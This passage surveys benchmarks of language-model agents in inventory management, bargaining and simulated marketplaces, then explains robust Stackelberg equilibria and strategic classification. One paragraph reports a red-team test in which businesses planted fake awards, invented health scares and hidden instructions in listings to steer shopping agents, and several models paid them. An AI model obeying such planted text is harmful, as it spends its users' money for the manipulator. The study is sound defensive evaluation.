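In one run, the simple rule cost $9,101, the Bayesian program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Its skill was 562/2,169, or 0.26.

Deb and Krishnan call the Bayesian program a fair reference because it reads the same dashboard as the agent. Some earlier benchmarks compared agents with programs that could see hidden facts, so an agent might have fallen short only because it lacked information. Deb and Krishnan disclose that their program still has the exact probabilities behind the simulation, such as the 85% chance that a congested port stays congested for another week, while the agents get only a description in words. This weakens the claim that any shortfall comes from acting badly rather than from lacking information. An agent may recognise that the port is blocked without knowing how long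 such blockages last, which it needs to know to place the right order.

The program is not optimal either. It chooses among only three order sizes and never pays for the reports that would reveal the state of the canal or the supplier. The agents beat it in 33 of 196 scored runs.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average delay in weeks | Skill | Runs cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
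| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models identified most of the problems, usually in the week the problems began, but two of them still scored below the rule that ignored every sign of trouble.

In the contract game, an informed agent can do worse than an uninformed rule. If bonuses of 4 and 7 are equally common, an agent that always works moderately averages 1.4 per round, and a perfect agent averages 1.6. An agent that correctly works hard when the bonus is 7, but also works hard half the time when it is 4, averages 1.4, a skill of 0. An agent that works hard every time averages 1.2, a skill of −1.

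### Doing too little and doing too much

The agents in STOCKTAKE erred in both directions. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 recognised in week 16 that the port was becoming congested and skipped its sea order. Later it declined to order more because it already had 104 units in transit, although those units were held up by the same congestion. It ended with four weeks of empty shelves, each costing between $660 and $823. The Bayesian program kept placing modest orders, which arrived as the port cleared.

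DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a two-week canal closure. It fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew goods in, and ordered 80 units when 117 were already on their way and customers wanted about 20 a week. It finished that run with a skill of −1.45.

The same model can make both kinds of error. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the simple rule in nine runs, and in all nine it spent more on air freight than the entire shortfall. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. In 87% of the runs with a spike in freight prices, it never fixed its rate, though it mentioned the spike in its explanations.

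How well a model does also depends on the kind of problem it faces, which an average score doesn't show. GPT-5.4 scored 0.86 when three or more problems struck at once but only 0.21 when problems were brief and isolated. Claude Sonnet 5 did best in long spells of port congestion (0.70) and worst when three or more problems struck at once (0.33). A buyer who picked an agent by its overall score could easily get the wrong one for the problems the buyer expects.

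The evidence on overreaction is weaker than the evidence on cost. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, read the agents' explanations and recorded which problems they named. The detection figures do not penalise false alarms, so an agent that named all six problems every week would be credited with detecting everything without delay. The two models with the worst skill were also the quickest to name problems, so they may have raised more alarms and responded to all of them. Deb and Krishnan checked this for Claude Sonnet 5 and found that about nine in ten of its air orders in the bad runs coincided with a real disruption. For the two weakest models, they rely on reading individual runs.

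How often a model runs out of stock is also a poor measure of how far it is from optimal. Claude Sonnet 5 ran out in 34% of the troubled weeks it had diagnosed correctly, compared with 19% of those it had missed, and the other models showed the same pattern. This is because severe problems are both easier to notice and more likely to cause shortages, not because diagnosis causes them. Deb and Krishnan therefore do not rank the models by this rate. Each model also played each 26-week sequence only once, so the averages over 50 sequences are much more reliable than any single run.

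### Bargaining with private information

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, set agents against one another in 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. The seller makes a product for 30 per unit, and the buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40. The two sides take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Both agents' prompts contain all the formulas and how much each side's payoff shrinks with every round of delay, but don't describe a good strategy.

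The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's offers and replies are best responses at every stage given its beliefs about the other, and each side updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule as it sees the other's moves. Equilibrium players here agree after 1.25 rounds on average.

In the main experiment, each of nine models bargained with a copy of itself, for 2,160 negotiations in all. Surplus is the total profit the two sides could make together.

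| Group | Models | Surplus before delay | Rounds | Surplus after delay | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro, Qwen3-Max | 98.9% | 3.25 | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, Qwen3-32B | 96.4% | 2.93 | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.0% | 2.75 | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All nine | | 95.4% | 2.98 | 66.2% | 6.5% |
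| Equilibrium | | 100% | 1.25 | 96.4% | none |

The agents look nearly optimal when delay is ignored. They reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the surplus. When Liang and Xu discounted the surplus for delay, the agents lost about a third of it. Which figure matters depends on how much value a deal loses with each round in practice. Two agents can exchange offers in seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the discounted figure as a stress test rather than a forecast. The discounted figure is more relevant to a firm whose managers approve every offer.

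A contract counts as loss-making if one side accepts terms with a negative expected profit, which both sides were instructed to refuse. Two models that do not reason at length before answering account for nearly all loss-making contracts. GPT-4o-mini was involved in one in 36.2% of cases and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%, compared with 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, the baseline model that does reason. The two models without reasoning are also the oldest, so the experiment does not show whether reasoning or age made the difference.

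In 109 of 138 loss-making contracts, the buyer paid more than the goods would bring in. This mistake is easy to make. If demand averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10, a buyer who orders 80 units might expect revenue of 80 × 60 = 4,800. But some units go unsold when demand is low, and the buyer can't sell more than 80 when demand is high. Expected sales are therefore only about 76 units, worth about 4,560. A buyer who pays 4,700 might expect a profit of 100, but the expected result is a loss of about 140.

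The stronger models made subtler errors. Across the nine models, sellers who opened the bargaining proposed 60.5 units on average, close to the midpoint between the two levels of demand. In equilibrium, the seller would instead choose terms that high-demand and low-demand buyers respond to differently, which would reveal the buyer's level of demand. Agents also split the surplus more evenly than theory predicts. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, the buyer got 40% of the surplus, compared with a predicted share of about 13%. When the seller was less patient, the buyer got 71% instead of 91%.

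### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent negotiating a supply contract might bargain badly because it has misjudged the other side. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Qwen3-235B-A22B negotiated the sale of a car, with ten terms to settle, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each side had its own randomly drawn priorities. In some trials, the researchers removed much of the uncertainty about the other side by giving the buyer, the seller or both a ranked list of the other's priorities.

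Such a list should be valuable, because a seller who learns that the buyer cares a lot about the colour and little about the delivery date can concede the colour and ask for a late delivery or a higher price in return. The informed agents took in the information. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of the informed buyers' statements about the seller's main priorities were correct.

They gained little from it. The researchers measured each side's result from 0, where it would rather walk away, to 1, its ideal deal:

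| Who had the list | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did somewhat worse. The seller's drop of 0.044 could be chance, since it is less than two standard errors with 100 trials per condition. Either way, the seller did not benefit from knowing the buyer's priorities.

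The transcripts suggest this happened because sellers moved their offers towards what they believed the buyer wanted without reliably asking for anything they valued in return. When a seller gave way on the car model or the interior, the final price was almost the same as when the buyer gave way. The price depended much more on the first figure either side mentioned than on how much the two sides cared about price.

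Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to name something to concede and something to demand before every offer. Individual offers looked more like trades, but the final deals were no more efficient. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 20%. To reach better deals, the agents evidently needed not only to state a sensible exchange but also to keep it consistent with their earlier and later offers.

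Training agents to be helpful may make them too accommodating, but this explains the sellers better than the buyers, who tended to hold back what they believed the seller wanted. How accommodating they are may also vary by model family. In Liang and Xu's trials, Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% of the surplus when it sold to flagship models from other companies, less than either of its rivals. The car sellers were Qwen models too, although Cosentino and colleagues also ran their experiments on DeepSeek-R1.

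### Shopping and the first offer

Shoppers face a different problem, since the best deal may come from a seller they never contact. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer and each business had its own agent. An order was worth twice the average price of the items if it met all the customer's requirements, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating, and nothing otherwise. The researchers knew every menu and price, so they could compute the best purchase for each customer.

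GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash came close to the optimum when the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, but the commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, still beat a rule that picks the cheapest business with the right items and ignores the other requirements.

When Bansal and colleagues lengthened the list of search results from 3 to 100 businesses, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A perfect shopper would not lose from having more options, because it could ignore the extra ones. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini-2.5-Flash contacted all of them but did not benefit from doing so.

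The agents' most consistent fault was preferring whichever proposal arrived first. They accepted the first of three proposals 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first every time. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, but in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring a contractor, the acceptance rates were 60% and 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. The order in which businesses appeared in the search results had little effect on the stronger models.

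Accepting the first proposal costs the customer nothing if all the proposals are equally good, so these acceptance rates alone do not measure a loss. The customer loses when a later proposal is better. Suppose three restaurants independently quote prices that are equally likely to fall anywhere between $8 and $12. The first quote averages $10, and the lowest of the three averages $9. If the meal is worth $20 to the customer, an agent that takes the first quote gives up, on average, $1 of a possible $11.

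Bansal and colleagues describe the behaviour as satisficing in Simon's sense. Its effect on sellers may matter more than its cost to the customer. If agents rarely look at a second proposal, a business gains more by answering quickly than by cutting its price.

### What greater capability fixes

More capable models make fewer outright blunders. The flagship group avoids the loss-making contracts seen in the baseline group, and the largest Gemma2 model shows almost none of the frequency bias seen in the smallest. In the simulated market, Bansal and colleagues had some businesses insert fake awards, invented health scares and hidden instructions into their descriptions. GPT-4o and the small open models often paid the businesses that did this, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

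The errors that persist have more to do with timing and proportion. Gemma2 tried no more buttons at 27 billion parameters than at 9 billion. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted nearly every manipulation, was among the models most likely to accept the first proposal. Flagship negotiators captured more of the surplus than baseline ones but took longer, so the two groups did equally well once the delay is taken into account. In STOCKTAKE, the four models were about equally good at identifying problems but differed widely in how well they decided what to spend on them.

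These comparisons rarely isolate one cause, because a flagship usually differs from a baseline model in size, age and training. In one test that held the model fixed, Liang and Xu had GPT-5.2 reason more. It reached agreement sooner, but it captured no more surplus before accounting for delay, and the split did not change.

Greater capability can also help one party at the other's expense. Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested this with employees' real belongings. Claude interviewed employees about what they wanted to sell and how they liked to haggle, and each got a custom agent that traded on Slack. Anthropic ran four parallel markets, two with only Opus and two with a mix of Opus and Haiku. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, participants in the mixed markets were randomly given Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and only one of the four markets determined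 which goods were actually exchanged.

VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that 69 employees' agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. On average, Opus agents sold an item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents and bought one for $2.45 less. Each difference is more than a tenth of the average deal, yet people with the weaker agent did not clearly notice their disadvantage. The experiment has no computed optimum, so it shows that one agent did better than the other but not how far either was from optimal.

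Liang and Xu found a similar advantage among OpenAI's models. When GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35.2% of the surplus. When the models swapped roles, the buyer, now GPT-5.2, got 52.3%. But the advantage did not carry over to negotiations between models from different companies, where Qwen3-Max did badly as a seller despite being a flagship. Someone choosing a negotiating agent therefore cannot rely on its general ability alone.

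### Is equilibrium the right yardstick?

The bandit and stock-keeping tasks have no opponent, so the best policy is the one that earns the most in a fixed environment. In bargaining, equilibrium play is guaranteed to be best only against an opponent who also plays the equilibrium, and the experiments above suggest that few language-model agents do.

This matters little for some measurements. The greatest surplus that a buyer and seller can create together depends on costs and demand, not on how they bargain. Agreeing to a contract with a negative expected profit is a mistake against any opponent if walking away costs nothing. The 95.4% and 19.2% in Liang and Xu's results are therefore sound measures of failure, whether or not equilibrium is the right benchmark.

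When flagship models from different companies bargained with one another, Gemini-3-Pro got the largest share of the surplus, with 66.7% as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller. It was also the furthest from equilibrium, so a score based on closeness to equilibrium would have ranked it last. As a buyer, it took on average 21.5 percentage points more than the benchmark, compared with 15.0 for Qwen3-Max and 9.5 for GPT-5.2.

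In the contract game, for example, the principal can offer a perfect agent a bonus of 2.01, and the agent's best response is moderate work, which earns it 0.004. Now suppose that the principal is easily discouraged and permanently raises the bonus to 6 if the agent idles once. An agent that idles in the first round gives up 0.004 and then earns 1.6 in every later round. Idling is therefore a much better policy against this principal, even though it is an error by the one-round benchmark.

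An agent that departs from equilibrium can also be wrong about its opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper wins an average of 0.25 per round against an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, while random play averages zero. But paper loses every round once the opponent switches to scissors. Game theorists call this weakness exploitability, measured by how much an opponent gains by playing the best reply to an agent's actual policy, compared with equilibrium play. Random play is the equilibrium in this game and has an exploitability of zero. This is the main reason to value equilibrium play against an unknown opponent.

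The equilibrium can also be a poor standard for judging how well the two agents do together. In the Traveler's Dilemma, they earn the most in total when both choose the highest quality, which is the choice furthest from equilibrium.

Testing an agent against copies of itself does not solve the problem. In such tests, Qwen3-Max looked like a strong buyer, taking 91.4% of the surplus, largely because the copy selling to it conceded so much. Gemini-3-Pro took only 53.9% as a buyer, against a copy that conceded as little as it did.

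Equilibrium theory can mislead the person who writes the agent's instructions. In theory, a patient bargainer gets a better deal, so a buyer who loses little from delay should want both its agent and the seller to know that. Liang and Xu varied the discount factor stated in the prompt while keeping the buyer's real cost of delay fixed at a discount factor of 0.9. For five of the nine models, the buyer did better on average when the prompt understated its patience. Liang and Xu chose the best of three settings after seeing the results, which exaggerates the gains somewhat, but a permutation test confirmed that the setting affected payoffs.

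A firm that wants to know what its agent will earn can most usefully compare the agent's play with the best reply to the agents it will actually meet. This best reply is harder to compute than an equilibrium, and it changes whenever either side updates its model. Liang and Xu therefore advise firms to simulate the exact pairing of models before they let an agent negotiate.

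## What does a party lose by planning for a perfect best response?

The two best bonuses in the contract game, 2 and 6, each give the principal 3.2 only if the agent breaks a tie in the principal's favour. If the agent idles at a bonus of 2, the principal earns nothing. If it works moderately at a bonus of 6, the principal earns 1.6. Neither choice lowers the agent's payoff, so an agent with even a tiny ε may make either one.

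The same difficulty arises in most Stackelberg games in which the leader can adjust its commitment by small amounts. The leader's best commitment tends to lie where the follower is indifferent between two replies but the leader prefers one of them.

A principal who looks only at the promised 3.2 also misses that the two bonuses differ in risk. If the agent tossed a coin whenever it was indifferent, the principal would average 1.6 with a bonus of 2 and 2.4 with a bonus of 6.

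### The price of a safety margin

Suppose the principal knows that the agent never picks an action that leaves it 0.2 or more worse off than its best action. To rule out idling, the principal must make moderate work better for the agent than idling by 0.2, so 0.4b − 0.8 = 0.2 and b = 2.5. This guarantees the principal an expected payoff of 0.4 × 7.5 = 3.0. To rule out moderate work as well, the principal must make hard work better for the agent than moderate work by 0.2, so 0.4b − 2.4 = 0.2 and b = 6.5. This guarantees the principal 0.8 × 3.5 = 2.8.

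Both plans need the same increase of 0.5, but a hard-working agent collects the bonus twice as often. In general, a margin of ε leaves the principal with 3.2 − ε if it aims for moderate work and 3.2 − 2ε if it aims for hard work:

| Error allowed for | Bonus for moderate work | Principal secures | Bonus for hard work | Principal secures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.125 | 3.15 | 6.125 | 3.10 |
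| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 2.8 | 7 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2.4 | 8 | 1.6 |

Allowing for any error, however small, therefore breaks the tie between the two plans. It also reverses their ranking by risk. The bonus near 6 is safer without a margin, but adding one makes the bonus near 2 better.

A margin that is slightly too small may have no effect. At a bonus of 2.4, an agent loses only 0.16 by idling, so one that tolerates losses of up to 0.2 may still idle.

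### Robust Stackelberg equilibrium

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) extends this calculation to every Stackelberg game with finitely many actions. For each commitment, the leader considers the follower's ε-best responses, defined here as replies that leave the follower less than ε short of its best payoff. The leader assumes the follower will pick whichever of these is worst for the leader, and chooses the commitment with the best worst case. The result is a robust Stackelberg equilibrium.

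If the definition included replies that lose the agent exactly ε, there might be no best plan. At a bonus of 2.5, for example, the agent loses exactly 0.2 by idling. The principal would have to pay slightly more than 2.5 to rule idling out, and for any such bonus, a smaller one would also work. Gan and colleagues prove that under their definition, which excludes these replies, a best plan always exists.

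The leader's robust payoff never rises as ε grows. It lies between the Stackelberg value and the maximin value, which is the most the leader can secure if the follower might do anything. Maximin planning is useless in the contract game, because the agent might idle, and then every bonus yields nothing. Gan and colleagues also construct a game, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, in which the plan for a perfect follower and the maximin plan both give the leader at least 0.25 less than the robust plan does.

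How much the leader loses by leaving a margin depends on a quantity called the inducibility gap, Δ. It is the largest number such that, for every follower action, the leader has a commitment that makes that action better for the follower than any other by at least Δ. In the contract game with bonuses from 0 to 10, idling is the follower's best action by 0.8 at a bonus of 0, moderate work by 0.8 at a bonus of 4, and hard work by 1.6 at a bonus of 10. The smallest of these differences is 0.8, so Δ = 0.8.

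If ε is smaller than Δ and the leader's payoffs are never negative, the leader loses at most a share ε/Δ of the Stackelberg value. The proof builds a safe plan by mixing two commitments. With probability 1 − ε/Δ, the leader plays its best plan against a perfect follower. With probability ε/Δ, it plays the commitment that makes the intended action better for the follower by Δ. The follower sees only these probabilities, so the intended action is better for it by at least ε on average.

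In the contract game with ε = 0.2, the principal would offer a bonus of 2 with probability 0.75 and a bonus of 4 with probability 0.25. The expected bonus is 2.5, as in the earlier calculation. The theorem's upper bound on the loss is 0.8, but the actual loss is 0.2. The bound is loose because it counts the leader's payoff from the mixed-in commitment as zero, and here that payoff is 2.4.

So the leader loses little by leaving a margin when it has a strategy that strongly favours the action it wants the follower to take. Once ε reaches Δ, the theorem no longer limits this loss, and the leader's payoff can drop abruptly.

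A leader facing an imperfect follower must also consider actions that a perfect follower would never take. Suppose the agent can take a careless shortcut that costs it 0.1, never succeeds, and leaves the principal with a repair bill of 5. Idling is always better for the agent, so a principal facing a perfect agent can ignore the shortcut. But at a bonus of 2, the shortcut leaves the agent only 0.1 worse off than its best action. That is within the margin, so the principal's worst case is a loss of 5. At a bonus of 2.5, the difference is 0.3, which is outside the margin, so the principal can rule the shortcut out.

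Finding the robust plan can be hard. The leader has to decide which set of actions to leave as ε-best responses, and the number of possible sets roughly doubles with each extra action. The method that Gan and colleagues use to prove existence may have to check every set, and there are up to 7 for three actions but more than a billion for thirty. They also prove that closely approximating the best plan is NP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast on every game. Their algorithm for finding a plan within a fixed error takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The difficult cases combine a small Δ with a large ε. When Δ exceeds ε, the mixing recipe quickly gives a plan within the bound above.

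A margin can also cover the principal's uncertainty about the agent's payoffs. If the estimate of each payoff may be wrong by up to 0.05, the estimated difference between two payoffs may be wrong by up to 0.1. The principal can then plan for errors of 0.3 instead of 0.2 by offering a bonus of 2.75, which secures 2.9. Gan and colleagues use this method to show that a leader can learn a nearly optimal robust plan from noisy samples of both sides' payoffs.

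### Stable policies

A leader needs no protection from errors that do it no harm. Collina, Roth and Shao (2023), in *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, build this into their definition of a stable policy, which they designed for agents that learn over many rounds. A policy is (β, γ)-stable if every action other than the intended one meets at least one of two conditions:

- it costs the agent at least β;
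- it costs the principal at most γ.

A bonus of 2.5 is stable with β = 0.2 and γ = 0, because idling and hard work each earn the agent at least 0.2 less than moderate work. A bonus of 5.9 is wasteful but also stable. The agent earns 1.56 from moderate work and 1.52 from hard work, so it may well choose hard work by mistake, but that would double the principal's earnings. A bonus of 6 is not stable, because the principal counts on hard work and loses 1.6 if the agent works moderately.

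Camara and colleagues avoided the problem in earlier work by assuming that any two actions with similar payoffs for the agent also have similar payoffs for the principal. The contract game violates this assumption at a bonus of 2, where idling and moderate work are equally good for the agent but their payoffs to the principal differ by 3.2. Collina and colleagues drop the assumption wherever they can construct a good stable policy.

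One such case is a contract that pays the agent a fixed share of the proceeds. The method finds the best share to offer an agent that settles near-ties in the principal's favour, then raises it until no harmful near-tie remains. A small increase is enough because there are at most k − 1 shares at which two of the agent's k actions tie for best. Between these shares, one action is best, and its lead grows with the distance from the nearest tie. In the contract game, a similar increase raises the bonus from 2 to 2.5, or from 6 to 6.5.

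Their other case is Bayesian persuasion, in which one party designs the evidence that another will see, with two possible states of the world. Suppose a drug has a 30% chance of working, and a regulator approves it if the evidence raises this chance to at least 50%. A company that wants approval can design a trial that every effective drug passes and that 43% of ineffective drugs also pass. The drug then passes 60% of the time, and a pass leaves the regulator indifferent between approving and rejecting it. If the regulator errs towards rejection, the company gets no approvals. A stricter trial, in which a pass means a 55% chance that the drug works, still gets the company approval 54.5% of the time.

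Collina and colleagues show with a counterexample that some games have no suitable stable policy. This might happen when two ways of working cost the agent the same and succeed equally often. No bonus for success can then make the agent prefer one to the other, even if one of them exposes the principal's customer data. Collina and colleagues exclude this case from their result for contracts by assuming that no two actions have the same cost. A principal in this position has to monitor the work or restrict what the agent can do.

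### When the follower's errors are harmless

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, so if the follower picks a reply that is worth 0.2 less to it than its best one, the leader gains 0.2. The follower often has replies that are almost equally good for it, but these are also almost equally good for the leader.

*Fragility and Robustness in Mean-payoff Adversarial Stackelberg Games* (Balachander, Guha and Raskin, 2020) proves this for games that go on forever, in which each side's payoff is its long-run average per step. In the zero-sum version, the follower's mistakes never reduce the leader's payoff below its guaranteed value. If the payoffs in the leader's model are wrong by up to some amount, the guarantee falls by no more than that amount. In games that are not zero-sum, an arbitrarily small mistake by the follower can reduce the leader's payoff by an arbitrarily large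 amount.

In one of their examples, a leader chooses between L and R. R gives the leader 8. After L, the follower chooses between an option that gives the leader 10 and one that gives it nothing. A perfect follower chooses the first, so the leader's best plan against it is L. But the follower's preference is slight. If the model's payoffs may be wrong by up to 0.6, the follower's true payoffs might be 9.45 for the option the leader wants and 9.55 for the other, and a leader that chose L would get nothing. A leader that allows for errors of up to 1.2 chooses R and gets 8.

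The allowance of 1.2 is twice the possible error in the payoffs because one payoff may be too high while the other is too low. Balachander and colleagues prove in general that a plan that is safe against replies that fall short of the best by a given amount is also safe against model errors half as large. A plan that is safe against model errors may still be unsafe against imperfect replies, because in a long game a follower can occasionally make a large mistake and lose only a little on average. A planner who allowed only for payoff errors would not predict these mistakes if the follower's usual action remained the best one throughout the range of possible errors.

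The principal can secure much less in the contract game if 0.2 limits the agent's average loss over many rounds instead of its loss from each decision. At a bonus of 2.5, the agent could then idle in every round. At a bonus of 4, it loses 0.8 in each idle round, so it can idle in at most 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, of the rounds. The principal then secures three quarters of 2.4, or 1.8. No other bonus secures more, whereas a limit on each decision would let the principal secure 3.0. Anyone who quotes an ε for an agent therefore needs to say whether it applies to every decision or only to the average. Collina and colleagues' guarantee concerns averages, and it depends on the same ratio, the agent's average shortfall divided by the margin β.

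Small errors do less damage when the follower's reply changes smoothly with the leader's action. *Solving Strongly Convex and Smooth Stackelberg Games Without Modeling the Follower* (Li and Han, 2023) studies a leader that doesn't know the follower's costs. The leader tries an action and several nearby ones, observes the replies, estimates which direction lowers its own cost, and moves that way. If every reply lies within ε of the best one and the game meets the paper's smoothness conditions, the leader ends up close to its optimum, with an error that shrinks with ε.

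Li and Han measure ε as a distance between actions, which can make errors look less harmful than a measure based on payoffs would. Suppose an agent can choose any success chance e between 0 and 1 at a cost of 5e². The principal still earns 10 from success, and its best bonus is 5, at which a perfect agent chooses e = 0.5 and the principal earns 2.5. If the agent chooses 0.45, the principal earns 2.25, a modest loss. But an agent that tolerates a payoff loss of 0.2 might choose 0.3, and the principal would then earn only 1.5. Smoothness prevents a sudden collapse in the principal's earnings, but a small loss for the agent can still mean a considerable loss for the principal.

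### Scoring rules and imperfect replies

Lenders, schools and websites that score people face a related problem. A bank that publishes a cut-off for loans gives applicants a reason to change whatever the score measures. Researchers call this strategic classification and model it as a Stackelberg game in which the bank moves first. Podimata (2025) reports in the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* that the vast majority of this work assumes applicants best respond.

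*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) argues that assuming a perfect best response leads to poor predictions. A perfect applicant either raises their score exactly to the cut-off or leaves it alone, since any other change takes effort and brings no benefit. Scores should therefore pile up at the cut-off and leave a gap just below it. Credit scores from 2003 show no such pattern around 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans. This evidence is imperfect because, as the paper acknowledges, lenders may also use other information and different cut-offs. The paper also cites restaurant ratings on Yelp, which the site rounds to the nearest half star. Restaurants could gain by using fake reviews to lift their average just past a rounding point, but the ratings show no significant jump there.

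On New York's high school exit exams, the number of students jumped at the pass mark because teachers were regrading papers to lift students just over it. The jump disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012. The teachers knew the rule and could set scores exactly, whereas students could only try to raise theirs by studying. So the perfect-response model fits best where people can set their score precisely.

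The model's conclusions about retraining are also fragile. Suppose a school sets a pass mark, observes the new scores, then updates the mark to separate qualified from unqualified students as accurately as possible. A mark is stable if this update leaves it unchanged. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that stable marks no longer exist if any positive fraction of students, chosen at random, do not respond strategically.

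Suppose students' natural scores are evenly spread, and the chance of being qualified rises steadily with the natural score, passing 50% at 60. Every student can add up to 10 points by cramming. If the pass mark is 66, everyone with a natural score between 56 and 66 crams to reach exactly 66. More than half of them are qualified, and nobody scores between 56 and 66, so the school has no reason to change the mark. Now suppose one student in ten never crams. Non-crammers who score between 60 and 66 fail although most are qualified, so the school lowers the mark to 60. Crammers with natural scores between 50 and 60 then all score 60. Most of them are unqualified, so the school raises the mark again, and the mark never settles.

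Assuming that people respond approximately optimally, or that some find it harder than others to change their features, does not remove the jumps in the predicted scores. Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a noisy response model, in which each person best responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. The errors differ from person to person, so the scores no longer pile up at one point, and stable rules exist again. Podimata describes other approaches. Some model applicants who misjudge how much each feature counts and may therefore do too much or too little. Chen and colleagues allow any response that changes a person's features by no more than a fixed distance.

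Assuming perfect replies makes the decision-maker too strict in these scoring problems, whereas in the contract game it makes the principal pay too little. A perfect agent offered a bonus slightly above 2 does what the principal wants, so an imperfect agent's errors hurt the principal. A perfect applicant games the score, so an applicant's failure to game it usually helps the bank. A bank that expects perfect gaming sets a very high cut-off, and honest applicants have to make an effort to clear it. Jagadeesan and colleagues call the average effort required of qualified people the social burden, and prove that, within a broad class of models, the best rule under perfect replies imposes the highest burden. The noisy response model leads to a lower cut-off.

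### Is worst-case planning too cautious?

An agent that tolerates a loss of 0.2 has no particular reason to pick the action that hurts the principal most, so a principal who plans for that action may give up money needlessly. Gan and colleagues anticipate this concern and reply that, when Δ is positive, the robust payoff rises to the Stackelberg value as ε shrinks to zero, so a principal with a nearly perfect agent gives up almost nothing.

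This answers the objection only for small errors. For larger ones, the leader must compare the cost of the margin with the risk it removes. At a bonus of 2, the principal earns 3.2 if the agent works moderately. Raising the bonus to 2.5 secures 3.0, which is worthwhile if the agent would otherwise idle more than 6.25% of the time. Covering errors of up to 1.0 requires a bonus of 4.5 and secures only 2.2, which is worthwhile only if the agent would otherwise idle more than 31% of the time.

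The comparison also assumes that a higher bonus prevents the error. Suppose that, whatever the bonus, an agent loses track of the task and idles in a tenth of all rounds. Raising the bonus from 2 to 2.5 then reduces the principal's average earnings from 2.88 to 2.70. A safety margin helps against agents that make a mistake less often when it would lose them more reward. A principal should test whether its agent behaves this way before paying for a safety margin.

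Worst-case planning requires little information. The leader needs only a limit on the follower's loss, while probabilistic models such as quantal response require an estimate of how often each error occurs. A leader with reliable data on error frequencies can usually do better by using them.

Caution can cost the principal much more when there are several followers. Suppose two agents work on one task, which succeeds with probability 0.8 if both work, 0.2 if one works and 0 if neither does. Working costs each agent 0.8, and success is again worth 10 to the principal. If each agent receives a bonus slightly above 1.33 on success, both working is an equilibrium, and the principal earns almost 5.9. Both idling is also an equilibrium, because an agent that works alone loses about 0.5. The principal can therefore end up with nothing even if neither agent makes a mistake.

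Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, call it "wishful thinking" for the leader to rely on followers reaching the equilibrium it prefers. They accept the usual assumption that a single follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, since an indifferent follower loses nothing by doing so. Several followers have no such reason to settle on the leader's preferred equilibrium, which may be worse for all of them than another. They therefore have the leader plan for the worst equilibrium for itself, including approximate equilibria in which each follower is within ε of its best response, and then let ε shrink to zero.

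In the example with two agents, the principal can rule out idling by offering one agent slightly more than 4, which is enough to make it work even if it expects to work alone. The other agent then needs only slightly more than 1.33, because it can expect the first to work. The principal is then guaranteed about 3.7, roughly a third less than it would get in the favourable equilibrium.

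## Can another party profit from knowing how an agent learns or errs?

A safety margin protects a principal from an agent's errors, but the principal can also profit from some of them. Suppose an agent works moderately whatever the bonus. If the principal offers no bonus, it earns 4 per round, more than the Stackelberg value of 3.2, while the agent loses 0.8. An agent that keeps learning from its results will eventually stop working without a bonus. But with several standard learning methods, this takes so long that a principal who knows the method can profit from the delay.

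### A bonus that stops after 100 rounds

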